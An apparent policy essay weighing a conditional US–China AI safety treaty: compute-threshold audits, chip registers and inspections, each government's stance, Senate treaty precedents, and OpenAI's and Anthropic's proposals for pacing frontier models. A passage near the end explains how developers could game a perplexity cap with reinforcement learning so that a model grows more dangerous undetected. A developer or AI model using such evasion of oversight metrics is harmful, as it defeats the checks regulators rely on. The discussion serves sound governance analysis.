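A conditional treaty would not restrict developers until their models came close to causing a global threat. The article *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* urges Trump and Xi to sign one. Scholefield and colleagues propose a version in which government safety institutes would audit models above a computing threshold during development. A country would have to pause a project only if an institute found an unacceptable risk.

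This would be easier to sign than the MIRI draft, because the United States would not have to give up its lead at once and China could keep trying to catch up. The US government's testing centre also has voluntary agreements with five of the largest American developers, which Washington could build on.

The two countries would find it hard to agree that the danger had arrived. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that today's tests can't certify a model as safe. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that passes may still be harmless, because making a weapon also takes practical skill. American and Chinese experts could disagree about the same result, particularly if a pause would hurt one country more. After the Hugging Face break-in, some researchers would have said that the condition had already been met, and OpenAI's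 competitors might have agreed more readily than OpenAI.

Scher and colleagues have a stronger objection. If governments wait until someone has trained a dangerous model, they will have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a successor, and chips will have spread further. Secure chips may also take years to develop, so two governments that waited for the warning sign before working on verification would have no way to check the pause they had agreed to. A sensible conditional treaty would start the chip register and inspections immediately and delay only the limit.

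### Where the two governments stand

The Trump administration opposes international rules on AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, though he said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has denounced "a globalist scheme of control", and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports. Trump also sees an advantage in being first. He told reporters in July that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

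The administration is more willing to restrain AI companies by itself. Trump's June executive order on frontier models created a voluntary scheme and ruled out mandatory licences. But in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as licensing in practice. The White House seems to object more to sharing control with other countries than to the controls themselves. A two-country agreement might therefore have a better chance than a global one, unless it put Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

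Xi speaks much more warmly of international rules. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in Shanghai. But Chinese officials present the organization as a way to spread AI and cooperate on innovation, and Beijing has not publicly endorsed a limit on training or foreign inspection of its data centres. China risks little by calling for coordination while Washington refuses, so only an American offer would really test what it would accept in a negotiation.

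The US Senate would be another obstacle. In 1999 the treaty banning nuclear tests won only 48 of the 67 Senate votes it needed, and opponents argued that other countries could hide small explosions. Computing clusters are easier to hide than explosions. Still, the United States kept to its own moratorium on tests for at least a quarter of a century afterwards, so a failed vote need not end restraint. The Senate did approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China has also joined, with 74 votes in 1997. Congress then passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Senators would probably demand the same exception for AI, and Beijing would copy it.

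Some supporters of US–China talks, such as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical practices and no arms-control-style bargaining. They are probably right about what is achievable in the next year or two. MIRI's plan also begins modestly, with declarations, shared information and secure communication channels, and introduces limits only in its third stage. The channel agreed in September would belong to the second stage. The two plans differ mainly on whether officials should start developing verification technology now. That work would be worth doing even if no treaty followed, because without it neither government could accept a limit later.

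### The companies' proposals

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

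OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A lower perplexity means better predictions. A perplexity of eight means that the model's prediction of the next fragment of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on perplexity would account for better algorithms, because perplexity is measured on the finished model.

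Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers could also game it by using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to make a model better at hacking or research instead of improving its predictions. The model could then become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same.

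On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

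One company can't slow the field much by itself. If the United States stopped alone, MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by American companies could still give the two governments a few months to negotiate, and it would weaken the claim that American developers will never accept limits. The companies could also let outside inspectors test workload checks in their data centres, since nobody has yet shown that the checks work on a frontier training run.

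A treaty would probably need both estimates of computing and tests of finished models. Inspectors can estimate computing from chips and electricity without seeing the model, and the tests would show when better algorithms had made the computing limit too high. The two governments would have to keep the test questions secret from developers in both countries, and each would want to help write them.
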